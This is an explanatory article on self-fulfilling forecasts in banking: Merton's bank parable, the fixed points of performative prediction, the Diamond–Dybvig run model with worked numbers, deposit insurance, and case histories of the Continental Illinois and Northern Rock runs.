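# Bank runs, currency attacks and market reflexivity as forecasts fulfilled by their readers

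## How a forecast can cause what it forecasts

A self-fulfilling forecast comes true, or becomes more likely to, because people believe it and act on it. Bank runs are the standard example. Depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money, and the withdrawals can make it fail. A self-defeating forecast becomes less likely to come true because people act on it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a traffic service that predicts a clear road, which drivers then switch to and fill. Sociologists, economists and, more recently, computer scientists have studied both kinds, and much of their work is about whether anyone can make a correct public forecast when the public reacts to it.

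### Merton's bank

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy". Merton (1948), *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, opens with a parable about the Last National Bank, which is flourishing in 1932. One Wednesday, depositors who have heard a rumor that the bank is insolvent line up at the tellers' windows. The line alarms other depositors, who join it, and the bank fails by the end of Thursday. Merton defined the prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" which evokes new behavior that "makes the originally false conception come true". Predicting a bank's failure may well alter its prospects, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. Merton observed that the prophet will later cite the bank's failure as proof of having been right all along.

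The rumor conflated two conditions. A bank is insolvent when it owes more than its assets are worth, and illiquid when it cannot raise cash in time. Say a bank owes its depositors $100 million and holds $20 million in cash and $85 million in sound loans. It is solvent by $5 million. If depositors ask for $60 million this week, the bank has to sell loans to raise another $40 million, and a buyer who knows it is in a hurry may pay only 60 cents on the dollar. At that price, the bank must sell about $67 million of loans, which leaves it with about $18 million of loans against $40 million of deposits. Its illiquidity has made it insolvent, so the rumor is now accurate.

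Economists would say that nothing was wrong with this bank's fundamentals, the facts that decide what a bank, currency or company is worth apart from what others expect of it. What changed was the depositors' choices. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own, and Merton's bank has two. If everyone leaves their money in, no single depositor gains by withdrawing, because the bank will pay next month as surely as today. If everyone withdraws, a depositor who waits gets whatever is left, so joining the line is sensible. (Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig later turned this reasoning into the standard formal model of a run.)

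Both outcomes are possible because withdrawing has strategic complementarity, meaning that each person gains more from withdrawing when more of the others do it. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) calls people "trackers" if they do what they expect most others to do and "hermits" if they do the opposite. Expectations tend to fulfill themselves among trackers, such as depositors in a run, and to defeat themselves among hermits, such as drivers looking for an empty road.

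Where two equilibria exist, a publicly seen event with no bearing on fundamentals can determine which one people settle on. Such an event is called a sunspot. Suppose the men from the steel plant had been in line on Wednesday only because the plant had moved payday forward. If passers-by had taken the line for a run and expected others to do so too, they could have started a real one.

### One bank, two correct forecasts

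A forecaster who wants to be right about such a bank has to allow for the forecast's own effect. Let p be the published probability that the bank will fail, and q(p) the true probability once depositors have read p and reacted. A fixed point is a published probability that equals the true probability after the reaction, so that p = q(p). Take this invented response:

q(p) = 0.05 + 0.9·p²/(p² + (1−p)²)

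If the forecaster publishes a 0% chance of failure, no depositors withdraw and the bank fails with probability 5%, from ordinary bad luck. If the forecast is 100%, all depositors withdraw and the bank fails with probability 95%. Between these forecasts, the probability of failure rises slowly at first, steeply around a forecast of 50%, then slowly again, as it would if few depositors withdrew at a forecast of 10% and nearly all did at 90%.

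Setting q(p) equal to p and clearing the fraction gives 2p³ − 3p² + 1.1p − 0.05 = 0, which factors into (p − 0.5)(2p² − 2p + 0.1) = 0. The solutions are 0.5 and (1 ± √0.8)/2, or about 0.053 and 0.947. A forecaster could therefore publish either 5.3% or 94.7% for the same bank, with the same loans on the same day, and be right. Any forecast other than these three solutions is wrong. After a forecast of 20%, for example, the true probability is about 10%, and after a forecast of 80% it is about 90%. If someone published 94.7% for a thousand such banks, about 947 would fail, and checking the forecasts against the results would reveal no error.

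The middle fixed point, 50%, is also correct, but it is unstable. If the forecaster publishes 45% instead, the true probability is 41%. Publishing 41% lowers it to 34%, and further corrections lead to 24%, 14%, 7% and finally 5.3%. Starting at 55% leads symmetrically up to 94.7%. This happens because the slope of the curve at 0.5 is 1.8, so a one-point error in the published number produces a 1.8-point error in the true one, and the gap widens with every round. At the two outer fixed points the slope is about 0.11, so each round shrinks the error to a ninth of its size. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) makes the general point that a forecaster who keeps revising in this way ends up honest, but which fixed point the revisions reach depends on accidents such as the starting value. Accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one outer fixed point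 over the other, so a forecaster who sees both has to choose between them.

Some banks are less exposed to what people say about them. The table compares the bank above with two others that have the same kind of curve but different constants: 0.05 and 0.3 for the strong bank, and 0.65 and 0.3 for the weak one.

| Bank | Chance of failure after a forecast of 0% | Chance of failure after a forecast of 100% | Correct forecasts |
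|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 5% | 35% | 5.1% |
| Vulnerable | 5% | 95% | 5.3%, 50%, 94.7% |
| Weak | 65% | 95% | 94.9% |

The middle bank is in the vulnerable range, where fundamentals are strong enough for a bank to survive only if people stay calm. A 95% forecast of failure is practically correct for both this bank and the weak one. Both will very probably fail after it, so the forecaster's record can't be used to tell the two cases apart. But if the forecaster had published 5% instead, the vulnerable bank would have survived about nineteen times in twenty, while the weak one would still have failed about two times in three.

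### The results of 1954

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with authority would invalidate itself by setting off activity that changed the outcome. Two papers formally challenged this claim in 1954: Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and a paper by Herbert Simon on election forecasts.

Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which change nothing because the forecaster keeps them quiet. They modeled the market for an ordinary commodity, in which suppliers decide how much to produce by the price they expect. A published price forecast P shifts that expectation, so the actual price p depends on the forecast, p = R(P). Say a forecast of $10 a bushel leads farmers to plant so much wheat that it sells at $6, and a forecast of $6 leads them to plant so little that it sells at $9. The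 $10 forecast is too high and the $6 forecast too low, so if the price responds to the forecast without jumps, some forecast between them is exactly right. Simon applied the same reasoning to election forecasts that move voters toward the candidate shown ahead (a bandwagon effect) or the one behind (an underdog effect).

In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's account of Simon's argument, the published forecast runs along the bottom of a square from 0 to 1, and the resulting outcome runs up the side. The two are equal along the diagonal. The response curve, which shows the outcome each forecast produces, starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. If the curve is continuous, it must meet the diagonal, so at least one forecast matches the outcome it produces. For a single number, this follows from the intermediate value theorem. For several forecasts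 at once, it follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

"Without lifting the pencil" is the continuity assumption, that a small change in the forecast can change the outcome only a little. Votes and depositors come in whole numbers, so the true curve is a staircase, but with a million voters the steps are too small to matter. Rules with thresholds are a more serious problem. Suppose a regulator rescues any bank whose published chance of failure is 50% or more, and that a bank fails with probability 10% if rescued and 70% if not. Every forecast below 50% is then too low and every forecast of 50% or more is too high, so no forecast is correct. This happens because the chance of failure jumps downward at the threshold. In a pure run, where a gloomier forecast can only make failure more likely, a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski guarantees a fixed point even if depositors react in jumps.

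Even where a correct public forecast exists, the forecaster may also be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole response R, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast, because that affects which value is correct. In his own model, where people can revise their expectations after each mistake, the 1954 results hold only if hermits make up a significant share of the crowd. Among trackers, the obstacle is credibility, because a public forecast can be correct if it is fully believed, even where no correct private forecast is possible. The bank example suggests why, since nobody can work out from the loans alone which equilibrium the depositors will choose, but an announcement they all believe settles it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a more general model of markets under uncertainty,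 a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well-behaved.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives the most recent answer, and a more hopeful one, about finding the forecast. It proves that a forecaster can learn to make predictions that match outcomes on average, across many chosen tests, without assuming that outcomes respond continuously to forecasts. The forecaster publishes forecasts, observes the reactions, and then picks at random among the forecasting rules already tried. In the regulator example, a forecaster could publish 49.9% two times in three and 50% otherwise. The average forecast and the average rate of failure would then both be about 50%, though each forecast would be far from the failure rate that followed it. Perdomo also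 shows that predictions can pass every such test and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. The method needs many observed reactions, since its error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of their number. It is therefore much better suited to predicting heart disease for thousands of hospital patients than to forecasting the collapse of one particular currency.

### Cause, timing, revelation or mere precedence

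A forecast that a bank will fail can come true because it caused the failure or because the bank was already doomed, so accuracy alone cannot show which happened in the historical cases. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, asks instead whether the outcome would have changed if the belief had been different and everything else the same. This test lets him relax Merton's requirement that the belief start out false. When police attack an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, it is hard to say whether the crowd was already violent, but one can still ask whether it would have dispersed had the police held back. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved mistake the belief for a mere reflection of the facts. That condition is too strict for finance, because a speculator who publishes a gloomy forecast may fully understand its effect, and so may the people who sell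 after reading it.

A forecast can affect when a bank fails or a currency is devalued as well as whether it happens, so asking what would have happened without the forecast has more than two possible answers. Suppose a bank closes a week after a newspaper forecast its closure. The forecast caused the failure if the bank would otherwise have survived, as Merton's would have. It changed the timing if bad loans would have closed the bank in the autumn and the forecast closed it in the spring. It revealed facts if the newspaper printed real losses that the bank's own accounts were about to show, and the depositors who ran would soon have done so anyway. It only preceded the failure if no depositor acted on it and the bank closed because a large borrower defaulted. These answers can overlap, because revealing losses often changes the date of the failure too. To distinguish them, one has to ask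 whether people were reacting to true news about the bank or to the prospect of one another's withdrawals.

It is hard to get evidence that a forecast caused a bank to fail. Medical researchers can give patients an inert injection, tell them it is morphine and measure the relief, but nobody can run that trial on banks. Biggs describes how economic historians instead test whether a bank's earlier accounts, together with outside economic shocks, predict its failure, and treat self-fulfillment as a plausible explanation for the failures left over. This method can wrongly suggest self-fulfillment when the real cause was missing from the accounts, and it can miss self-fulfillment when a predicted failure still needed a scare to bring it on.

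Merton's evidence was that bank suspensions in the United States averaged 635 a year in the 1920s and 2,276 a year around the crash of 1929, then fell to 28 a year in the twelve years after the government began to insure deposits. Insured depositors have little reason to run, so one would expect this drop if fear had been closing sound banks. But other banking laws took effect at about the same time, and thousands of banks, presumably the weaker ones, had already closed. To show that a forecast caused a run on a single bank or currency, one usually needs to know who read it, how soon afterwards the money moved, what else people learned that day, and how sound the bank's or country's finances were.

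## The Diamond–Dybvig model of a run on a sound bank

Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, explained why a bank would promise to pay all its depositors on demand when it can't, which Merton's parable does not explain. Depositors want that promise because they do not know when they will need their money, but making it exposes the bank to runs. Diamond and Dybvig shared the 2022 prize in economic sciences with Ben Bernanke for research on banks and financial crises (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2022*, 2022).

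### Why the bank promises more than it has

The model has three dates. At date 0, people invest their savings in a project that pays off at date 2. Anyone who pulls out at date 1 gets back only what they put in. At date 1, each person learns whether they need cash immediately or can wait. Nobody else can observe this, so everyone would claim to need cash early if they were insured against it, and an ordinary insurer could not cover the risk.

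Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, works through an example with 100 people who each have 1 to invest in a project that pays 1 at date 1 or 2 at date 2. Of the 100, 25 will need their money early, so someone who invests alone has a one-in-four chance of getting 1 and a three-in-four chance of getting 2. A bank can pool everyone's money and offer 1.28 at date 1 or 1.813 at date 2. The average payment is lower (1.68 instead of 1.75), but the gap between early and late payments is smaller. Diamond assumes that people value a payment of c at 1 − 1/c, so an extra 0.28 matters more to someone with 1 than to someone with 2. On this scale, the average value is 0.375 for investing alone and 0.391 for the deposit, which is the highest the bank can offer.

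If only the 25 depositors who need cash withdraw, the bank pays them 32 in total. The remaining 68 grows to 136 by date 2, which gives the other 75 depositors 1.813 each. That is more than the 1.28 they would get by withdrawing early, so they wait. This is the good equilibrium, and the bank does not have to know who needs the money.

### From 25 withdrawals to 100

At date 1 the bank has promised 1.28 to each depositor who asks, or 128 if everyone asks, but its assets would fetch only 100. It pays depositors in order of arrival until the money runs out. If a fraction f of depositors withdraw early, each depositor who waits gets 2(1 − 1.28f)/(1 − f), or nothing if the bank has run out of money.

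| Early withdrawals | Payment to each depositor who waits | Better choice for someone who can wait |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.81 | Wait |
| 40 | 1.63 | Wait |
| 50 | 1.44 | Wait |
| 56 | 1.29 | Wait |
| 57 | 1.26 | Withdraw |
| 70 | 0.69 | Withdraw |
| 79 or more | 0 | Withdraw |

Waiting and withdrawing pay the same when f = 0.72/1.28 = 0.5625. Above this tipping point of about 56% expected withdrawals, even depositors who don't need cash should withdraw. If all 100 do, the first 78 get 1.28 each, the next gets the last 0.16, and the remaining 21 get nothing. Depositors average 1 each, which is worse than if they had invested alone, because the 75 who could wait would then have had 2 each. The bank fails even though its assets were sound and would certainly have paid 200 at date 2 if it had kept them all.

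As with the vulnerable bank above, a forecaster could correctly predict either of two outcomes, in this case 25 withdrawals or 100. The tipping point corresponds to the unstable 50% forecast in that example. If everyone believed a forecast of 50 withdrawals, only 25 would withdraw, but if everyone believed a forecast of 60, all 100 would. Diamond notes that even a forecast of 99 would be wrong, because everyone who believed it would withdraw.

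The bank could prevent runs by promising only 1 at date 1, since its assets would then cover every claim. But depositors would get only what they could get by investing alone. Diamond and Dybvig conclude that a deposit contract of this kind protects people against an early need for cash only if it also permits runs.

### What can start a run

In the model, anything that leads depositors to expect a run will cause one. Diamond and Dybvig's examples are a bad earnings report, a run at another bank, "a negative government forecast", and sunspots. Diamond adds that nearly everyone must see the event and believe that others have seen it, because withdrawals rise from 25 to 57 only if 32 of the 75 patient depositors change their minds. A newspaper story about a bank's poor performance could start a run even if many readers knew it was false, since they might expect other readers to act on it. He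 therefore suggests that banks should have large lobbies, so that lines do not reach the street, and should raise money from people who do not all follow the same news.

In *Do Sunspots Matter?*, Arifovic and Jiang (2014) tested whether an uninformative forecast could play this role. They had groups of ten people play a simplified version of the bank game for 50 rounds. Before each round, everyone saw a forecast that withdrawals would be high or low. The experimenters told participants that the forecasts were randomly generated, but had arranged for them to come true in the practice rounds. When waiting paid off only if about seven of the ten waited, four of six groups followed the forecasts throughout. They averaged at most about two withdrawals after a low forecast and about eight after a high one. The other two groups followed the forecasts at first but ended up withdrawing every time.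 When only two people had to wait for waiting to pay off, nearly everyone waited whatever the forecast, and when nine had to wait, nearly everyone withdrew. All three versions have two equilibria, so in theory the forecasts could have mattered in each.

Larger groups were harder to coordinate. In *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment*, Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues (2020) ran the game with groups of 78 to 90 people as well as groups of ten. In the version that required about 70% to wait, all eight large groups ended in a run, and only two of twelve small groups settled on following the forecasts. When only half had to wait, every group of either size learned to wait. These results count against the idea that any public event can move a large crowd between equilibria. They are weaker evidence about trusted forecasters, because the participants knew the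 forecasts came from someone with no special knowledge.

Goldstein and Pauzner (2005), in *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, objected that the 1983 model gives no way to calculate how likely a run is. Without that probability, one cannot say whether people are better off with the bank. Suppose that a run in Diamond's example simply gave everyone their 1 back. The deposit would then be better than investing alone only if the chance of a run was below about 4%, and nothing in the model indicates whether it is 1% or 20%. (Goldstein and Pauzner's own version gives depositors slightly different private information about the bank's prospects, and a run then occurs only when those prospects fall below a cutoff.)

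### Three zones

The bank in the 1983 model cannot make bad investments, so only a run can destroy it. In *Bank Failures*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) compare runs with ordinary losses by using a model in which loan quality varies. Suppose a bank has 10 in cash and 90 in loans, funded by 90 in deposits and 10 from its owners. Let θ be the gross return on the loans, so the bank gets back exactly what it lent if θ = 1 and loses a fifth of it if θ = 0.8. All the depositors know θ. If they ask for more than the 10 in cash, the bank goes into receivership, where an official collects the loans for the bank's creditors. Suppose also that receivership destroys 25% of the loans' value.

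Two thresholds divide the possible returns into three zones:

- The solvency threshold is (deposits − cash)/loans = 80/90, or about 0.89. Below it, the bank cannot repay its depositors even if they all wait.
- The liquidity threshold is (deposits − cash)/(0.75 × loans) = 80/67.5, or about 1.19. Above it, the bank can repay everyone even after a run.

If θ = 0.8, the bank has 72 from its loans and 10 in cash to cover 90 in deposits. It will fail in any case, and depositors run because the first in line can still get their cash in full. A gloomy forecast could at most bring the failure forward. If θ = 1.2, the loans fetch 81 in receivership, enough to repay the 80 still owed after the cash has gone. Depositors can safely wait whatever the others do, so fear alone cannot sustain a run.

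The vulnerable range lies between the thresholds. A bank with θ = 1 is in this range even though all its borrowers repay. It has 100 to cover 90 in deposits and survives if depositors stay calm. But if they run, the cash covers the first 10 of withdrawals, and the loans fetch only 67.5 against the other 80, or about 84 cents on the dollar. Each depositor therefore has good reason to run if the others do. In this example, the bank would need a return of about 19% on its loans to be safe from a run without help.

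Other features of the bank can narrow the range or move it. If the same bank had 70 in deposits and 30 from its owners, the thresholds would fall to about 0.67 and 0.89, and a return of 1 would be safe. If it kept its 90 in deposits but could borrow up to 90% of its loans' value from other banks, the liquidity threshold would fall from 1.19 to about 0.99. Correia and colleagues also consider "sleepy" depositors, who never withdraw. If depositors holding 80 of the 90 are sleepy, the others can't exhaust the cash, and even an insolvent bank stays open until its losses come due.

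These thresholds do not determine how likely a run is within the vulnerable range. Correia and colleagues note that a sunspot might be equally likely to start a run at any bank in that range, but they find it more realistic that the chance of a run is higher at weaker banks.

### Stopping withdrawals

In the 1983 model, a bank can prevent a run by suspending withdrawals after a set number. Suppose Diamond's bank pays the first 25 people in line and then closes its counter until date 2. Depositors who wait will get 1.813 no matter how many people try to withdraw, so they have no reason to join a run. The bank never has to turn anyone away, as long as depositors believe that it would. It could also set the limit at 50, since the remaining depositors would still get 1.44, more than the 1.28 they could get by running.

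A Cato Institute essay uses this result to criticize people who cite the 1983 paper as proof that banks need government support. In the basic model, a clause in the deposit contract is enough to prevent a run. Diamond and Dybvig's case for government insurance depends on the further assumption that the bank does not know how many people will need cash. If it stops at 50 withdrawals and 60 people have real needs, ten of them go without. *Preventing bank runs*, a later paper on the model, points out that when any number of withdrawals could reflect real needs, the number alone does not reveal a panic. The bank also has to pay the first people in line before it knows how many others will come, so it can't adjust their payments to the total.

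Before deposit insurance, banks in the United States often suspended withdrawals. Correia and colleagues describe how associations of banks did this together, had the troubled banks' books checked, and reopened those they judged solvent. Depositors and local businesses had to manage without the money in the meantime.

### Insuring deposits, and the cost

Deposit insurance guarantees the promised payment no matter how many people withdraw. If all 100 of Diamond's depositors withdrew at date 1, the government would owe them 128 and the bank's assets would cover 100. Diamond and Dybvig's solution is a tax that the government sets after counting withdrawals and can collect even from people who have already left with their cash. If more people withdraw than could need to, the tax takes back 0.28 from each of them, leaving them with 1. The government returns the surplus to the bank, so that anyone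 who waited gets 2. Waiting therefore pays more for anyone who doesn't need the money at date 1, whatever the others do. When the number of people with real needs is known in advance, the guarantee prevents the run and the government never has to collect the tax. A private insurer cannot tax anyone, so it would have to hold enough reserves to make its promise believable.

A central bank that lends to troubled banks could also prevent runs, but Diamond and Dybvig warn that if it can choose whether to lend, depositors may run because they expect it to refuse. Deposit insurance avoids this problem by committing the government in advance, but depositors still have to trust the commitment. According to the Cato Institute essay, even insured depositors ran on Hartford Federal Savings and Loan in 1982, after a newspaper accurately reported that the S&L had lost a record $7.3 million the year before.

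The main drawback of insurance is that it encourages banks to take risks. Suppose that a bank has 90 in insured deposits and 10 from its owners. It can invest the 100 safely and get back 102, or gamble on an even chance of 120 or 80. The gamble returns less on average, but the owners prefer it because they end up with 30 or nothing, an average of 15, instead of a certain 12. When the gamble fails, the insurer pays the missing 10. Uninsured depositors would bear that loss, so they would demand more interest or take their money elsewhere. Diamond and Dybvig expected that insurance would have to come with regulation, although their model leaves this problem out because its investments carry no risk.

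Correia and colleagues review evidence that deposit insurance can encourage risky banking. Some American states insured deposits before the federal government did. Calomiris and Jaremski found that insured banks in these states expanded their lending during the farm boom of the First World War while running down their cash and capital. These banks suffered heavy losses when crop prices fell. When Denmark temporarily insured all deposits during the 2008 financial crisis, money flowed disproportionately to weaker banks with riskier loans. Insurance also removes some of the pressure that used to close insolvent banks. In the United States, supervisors now usually decide when a failing bank closes, and they may let it keep losing money for too long.

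## A rumor about Continental Illinois and a news report about Northern Rock

In May 1984 Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank and one of the ten largest in the United States, lost about 30% of its funding in ten days after rumors that it was about to fail. In September 2007, customers of the British mortgage bank Northern Rock lined up to withdraw their savings after the BBC correctly reported that the bank had sought emergency support from the Bank of England. The rumors about Continental Illinois were mostly false, but both banks were already in trouble.

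### Continental's loans and lenders

In the mid-1970s, Continental set out to become one of the country's largest lenders to companies. These loans grew from about $5 billion in 1976 to more than $14 billion in 1981, according to *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"*, a history by the FDIC, the federal agency that insures bank deposits. They included $1 billion of oil and gas loans bought from Penn Square, a bank in an Oklahoma City shopping center. A year before Penn Square failed in July 1982, a young vice president at Continental warned her superiors about it, but they largely ignored her report, according to Time's *Betting Billions on a Bank*.

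Loans to Latin America then went bad too. By the end of March 1984, Continental had $2.3 billion in nonperforming loans, on which borrowers had fallen behind. Its shareholders' equity was only $1.8 billion, according to figures in the House Banking Committee's *The Financial Performance of Continental Illinois National Bank* (1984). The bank avoided a loss for the quarter only by selling its profitable credit card business. By the end of April its shares had fallen below $14, from $26 the previous September.

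Illinois law did not allow banks to open branches, so Continental had few ordinary savers. It borrowed most of its money from other banks, companies and investment funds, much of it for very short periods. It had to raise about $8 billion each day, a fifth of its funding, according to *Federal Assistance to Continental Illinois Corporation and Continental Illinois National Bank*, Isaac's (1984) testimony to Congress as chairman of the FDIC.

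Few of these lenders were insured. Carlson and Rose (2016) report in *Can a Bank Run Be Stopped?* that the FDIC insured only about 15% of Continental's deposits at the last count before the run. Deposits from abroad did not qualify, and many domestic ones far exceeded the $100,000 limit. Isaac's figures for May 1984 imply an even smaller insured share, with slightly more than $3 billion in insured accounts and more than $30 billion in other claims.

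### What the news agencies reported

Rumors that Continental might fail or have to merge began circulating around Monday, May 7. On Tuesday, a Dow Jones market news service carried the rumor along with the bank's denial. On Wednesday, Reuters asked Continental about rumors that it was heading for bankruptcy, and the bank called them "totally preposterous". At the Chicago Board of Trade, people told one another that Continental's traders had suddenly left the floor, although the traders were in plain view across the pit.

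The main claims were not all equally false, and some of them came closer to the truth as the run went on.

| Claim | When it began to circulate | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Continental was close to bankruptcy | Its books showed more assets than debts, but its loans were getting worse | It needed a government rescue within ten days |
| Japanese institutions were going to buy it | Untrue, according to Time | Regulators spent two months looking for a buyer and found none |
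| The bank's federal supervisor had asked other banks to help it | The supervisor denied it | Sixteen banks agreed to lend it $4.5 billion on May 14 |

The last claim was a self-fulfilling forecast. Some creditors withdrew their money after hearing that Continental needed aid, and other banks came to its aid because creditors had withdrawn billions of dollars. Time called the rumors a "self-fulfilling prophecy".

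Who first published the merger story is less clear. Time credited Commodity News Service, an American agency, and said others repeated the story around the world. The Christian Science Monitor's *Chronology Of Continental's collapse* refers to rumors spread by "Japanese and other news agencies", without naming them. Some later retellings blame a Japanese agency for mistranslating "rumor" as "disclosure". Neither the FDIC's account of the run nor Carlson and Rose's mentions such an error, so there is little reason to think it contributed much to the run. In any case, Dow Jones had already published the rumor in English, and Carlson and Rose cite reports that its articles made lenders more worried even though they included the denial.

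### Why the official denial failed

On Thursday, May 10, the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official who supervised Continental, broke his office's rule against commenting on individual banks and denied having sought help for Continental. He said his office knew of no "significant changes in the bank's operations, as reflected in its published financial statements", that could justify the rumors. The withdrawals continued, and by Friday Continental had borrowed $3.6 billion from the Federal Reserve to replace lost deposits.

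The statement's narrow wording was one weakness. Continental's published accounts already showed $2.3 billion in bad loans, so creditors worried about those loans learned nothing from hearing that the accounts had not changed. The Comptroller's examiners had rated the bank 4 in 1983, on a scale where 5 is the worst. Making a statement at all may also have alarmed people, because the government had last done so in 1974, about Franklin National Bank, which later failed. The *Wall Street Journal* pointed this out on May 21, and some bankers had presumably remembered it before then.

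But even a more convincing denial would have given creditors little reason to stay. In 1983 Continental had been paying between a quarter and half a percentage point extra on some of its borrowing. A company that lent it $10 million overnight at half a point a year above the usual rate would earn about $137 in extra interest. If the bank's failure would cost the company 10% of its money, or $1 million, lending for another night would be worthwhile only if the chance of failure that night was below about 1 in 7,300. Like the readers of Diamond's false newspaper story, a creditor could think the rumor was nonsense and still put the chance of failure higher than that. The Comptroller had given an opinion about the bank's condition but had not promised to cover creditors' losses.

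### Who withdrew, and how fast

Over the weekend of May 12–13, Continental arranged the $4.5 billion credit line from sixteen large banks and announced it on Monday. The line was too small, and smaller American banks that kept money at Continental also began to withdraw it. Between May 8 and May 17, according to Carlson and Rose, private funding fell by about $10 billion, or 30% of the bank's liabilities. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost 10% of its deposits in about two weeks in 2008.

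Time's *Rumors and rising interest rates send jitters through the banking world*, written during the crisis, reported that customers were withdrawing $8 billion a day. Continental's actual loss of funding averaged a little over $1 billion a day. At $8 billion a day, it would have lost all its funding within a week. The reported figure matches Isaac's estimate of what the bank had to raise every day, so it may be the amount that came due daily, most of which lenders renewed.

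Carlson and Rose also had monthly records for nearly 600 of the bank's creditors. They studied 109 American banks outside the group that supported Continental and found that the median bank cut its average lending to Continental by about 40% between April and May. Because these are monthly averages, a bank that withdrew everything on May 9 would show a cut of only 74%. A cluster of banks cut their average lending by 90% or more, so they must have taken out a lot of money before the general run.

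Carlson and Rose found that the banks that withdrew most in May tended to be smaller, farther from Chicago and better supplied with cash and other liquid assets. Fear of losses does not seem to have been the main motive, since they found little sign that the banks with the most at stake left first. They infer that banks that kept a lot of cash were especially unwilling to have money stuck in Continental.

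Foreign banks were 20 to 30 percentage points less likely than these American banks to withdraw more than half their money between April and May. This is evidence against the idea that news reports in Japan drove the run, but it does not rule it out, because many deposits in the overseas dollar market had three-month terms and depositors could not always withdraw them immediately.

### A guarantee that creditors did not fully trust

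The Comptroller, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve announced a rescue on Thursday, May 17, in a *Joint News Release* (1984). The FDIC promised that "all depositors and other general creditors of the bank will be fully protected", whatever the size of their claims. The FDIC and a group of commercial banks put $2 billion into the bank, and the Federal Reserve promised to meet any unusual need for cash.

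Accounts conflict about what happened next. The staff report in the House Banking Committee's *Continental Illinois National Bank* (1985) describes withdrawals as continuing "virtually unabated". Isaac told Congress that the program had worked well at first, because Continental's emergency borrowing fell from $9.4 billion on May 18 to $8.2 billion a month later. Carlson and Rose's daily data support him for that first month. They show private funding roughly stable until late June, when it began to fall again. By July 26 it was $7 billion lower than on May 17.

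In the Diamond–Dybvig model, full insurance removes any reason to run, but Continental's creditors had reasons to leave that the model omits. The FDIC had given few details of how it would keep its promise. Isaac blamed almost daily press speculation about what form the permanent rescue would take. In this second phase, banks that had lent Continental a lot relative to their own size were more likely to withdraw. Carlson and Rose suggest that these banks still feared losses, or feared being named in the press as large lenders to a troubled bank.

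Funding steadied only after July 26, when regulators announced a permanent plan. The FDIC bought $4.5 billion of bad loans for $3.5 billion, put $1 billion of capital into the bank's parent company in exchange for the right to an 80% stake, and replaced the top managers. Even then, money market funds could not return until rating agencies raised the bank's ratings.

### What the rumor changed

The rumor helped cause the run. Continental's liabilities had fallen only slightly between the end of 1983 and May 8, but creditors withdrew nearly a third of that funding in the next nine days. Paul Volcker, who then chaired the Federal Reserve, later told Carlson and Rose that the timing had surprised him. The rumor added little accurate information. Continental had announced its bad loans in April, and the details that were new in May, such as the Japanese buyers, were wrong.

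It is harder to tell whether Continental would have survived without the rumor or only collapsed later. Isaac maintained that the bank was never insolvent on its books, which showed $2.2 billion of capital and reserves on May 17. According to Time, it had tightened its lending and was carrying out a recovery plan. These facts put it in the vulnerable range of the three-zone model.

But the books probably overstated Continental's health. The bank reported a loss of $1.2 billion for the second quarter, and the FDIC eventually estimated its own loss at about $1.1 billion, even though the original shareholders had lost nearly everything. Some of this damage may have come from the run, which forced the bank to borrow at higher rates. Still, a bank that held these loans and had to raise a fifth of its funding every day would have struggled to get through another bad quarter. The evidence best supports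 the view that the rumor changed the timing of the collapse. The rumor may also have caused it, because nobody knows whether Continental could have shrunk and recovered if its lenders had stayed calm through the summer.

### Northern Rock before the queues

Northern Rock started as a building society, a savings and mortgage bank owned by its members, and sold shares to the public in 1997. *Reflections on Modern Bank Runs* (Shin, 2008) reports that its assets rose from £17.4 billion to £113.5 billion between June 1998 and June 2007, while its retail deposits rose only from about £10 billion to £24 billion. It raised the rest by selling bonds backed by its mortgages and by borrowing from institutional investors, which bankers call wholesale funding. It had almost no subprime loans (mortgages to people with poor credit).

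On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas announced that it was closing three investment vehicles that held American subprime assets. Lending in the short-term money markets almost stopped. Northern Rock told its regulator, the Financial Services Authority, about its funding problems on August 13, and the Bank of England learned of them the next day. For a month, the authorities privately looked for a solution, possibly a takeover by another bank. Northern Rock had planned to sell about £5 billion of mortgage-backed notes in September, but it could not sell any.

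Shin calls wholesale lenders' refusal to renew their loans "the true run on Northern Rock". The bank's liabilities before and after the crisis show which kinds of funding it lost.

| Source of funding | June 2007 | December 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage-backed notes | £45.7 billion | £43.1 billion | −6% |
| Covered bonds (long-term bonds secured on mortgages) | £8.1 billion | £8.9 billion | +10% |
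| Other wholesale funding | £26.7 billion | £11.5 billion | −57% |
| Retail deposits | £24.4 billion | £10.5 billion | −57% |
| Bank of England loan | none | £28.5 billion | |

Wholesale lenders and savers withdrew the same share of their money over these six months, but the dates show that the wholesale lenders left first. The market for short-term loans against mortgage assets contracted sharply in the week after August 8, and the bank was asking its regulator for help by the following Monday. Savers did not line up at its branches until September 14.

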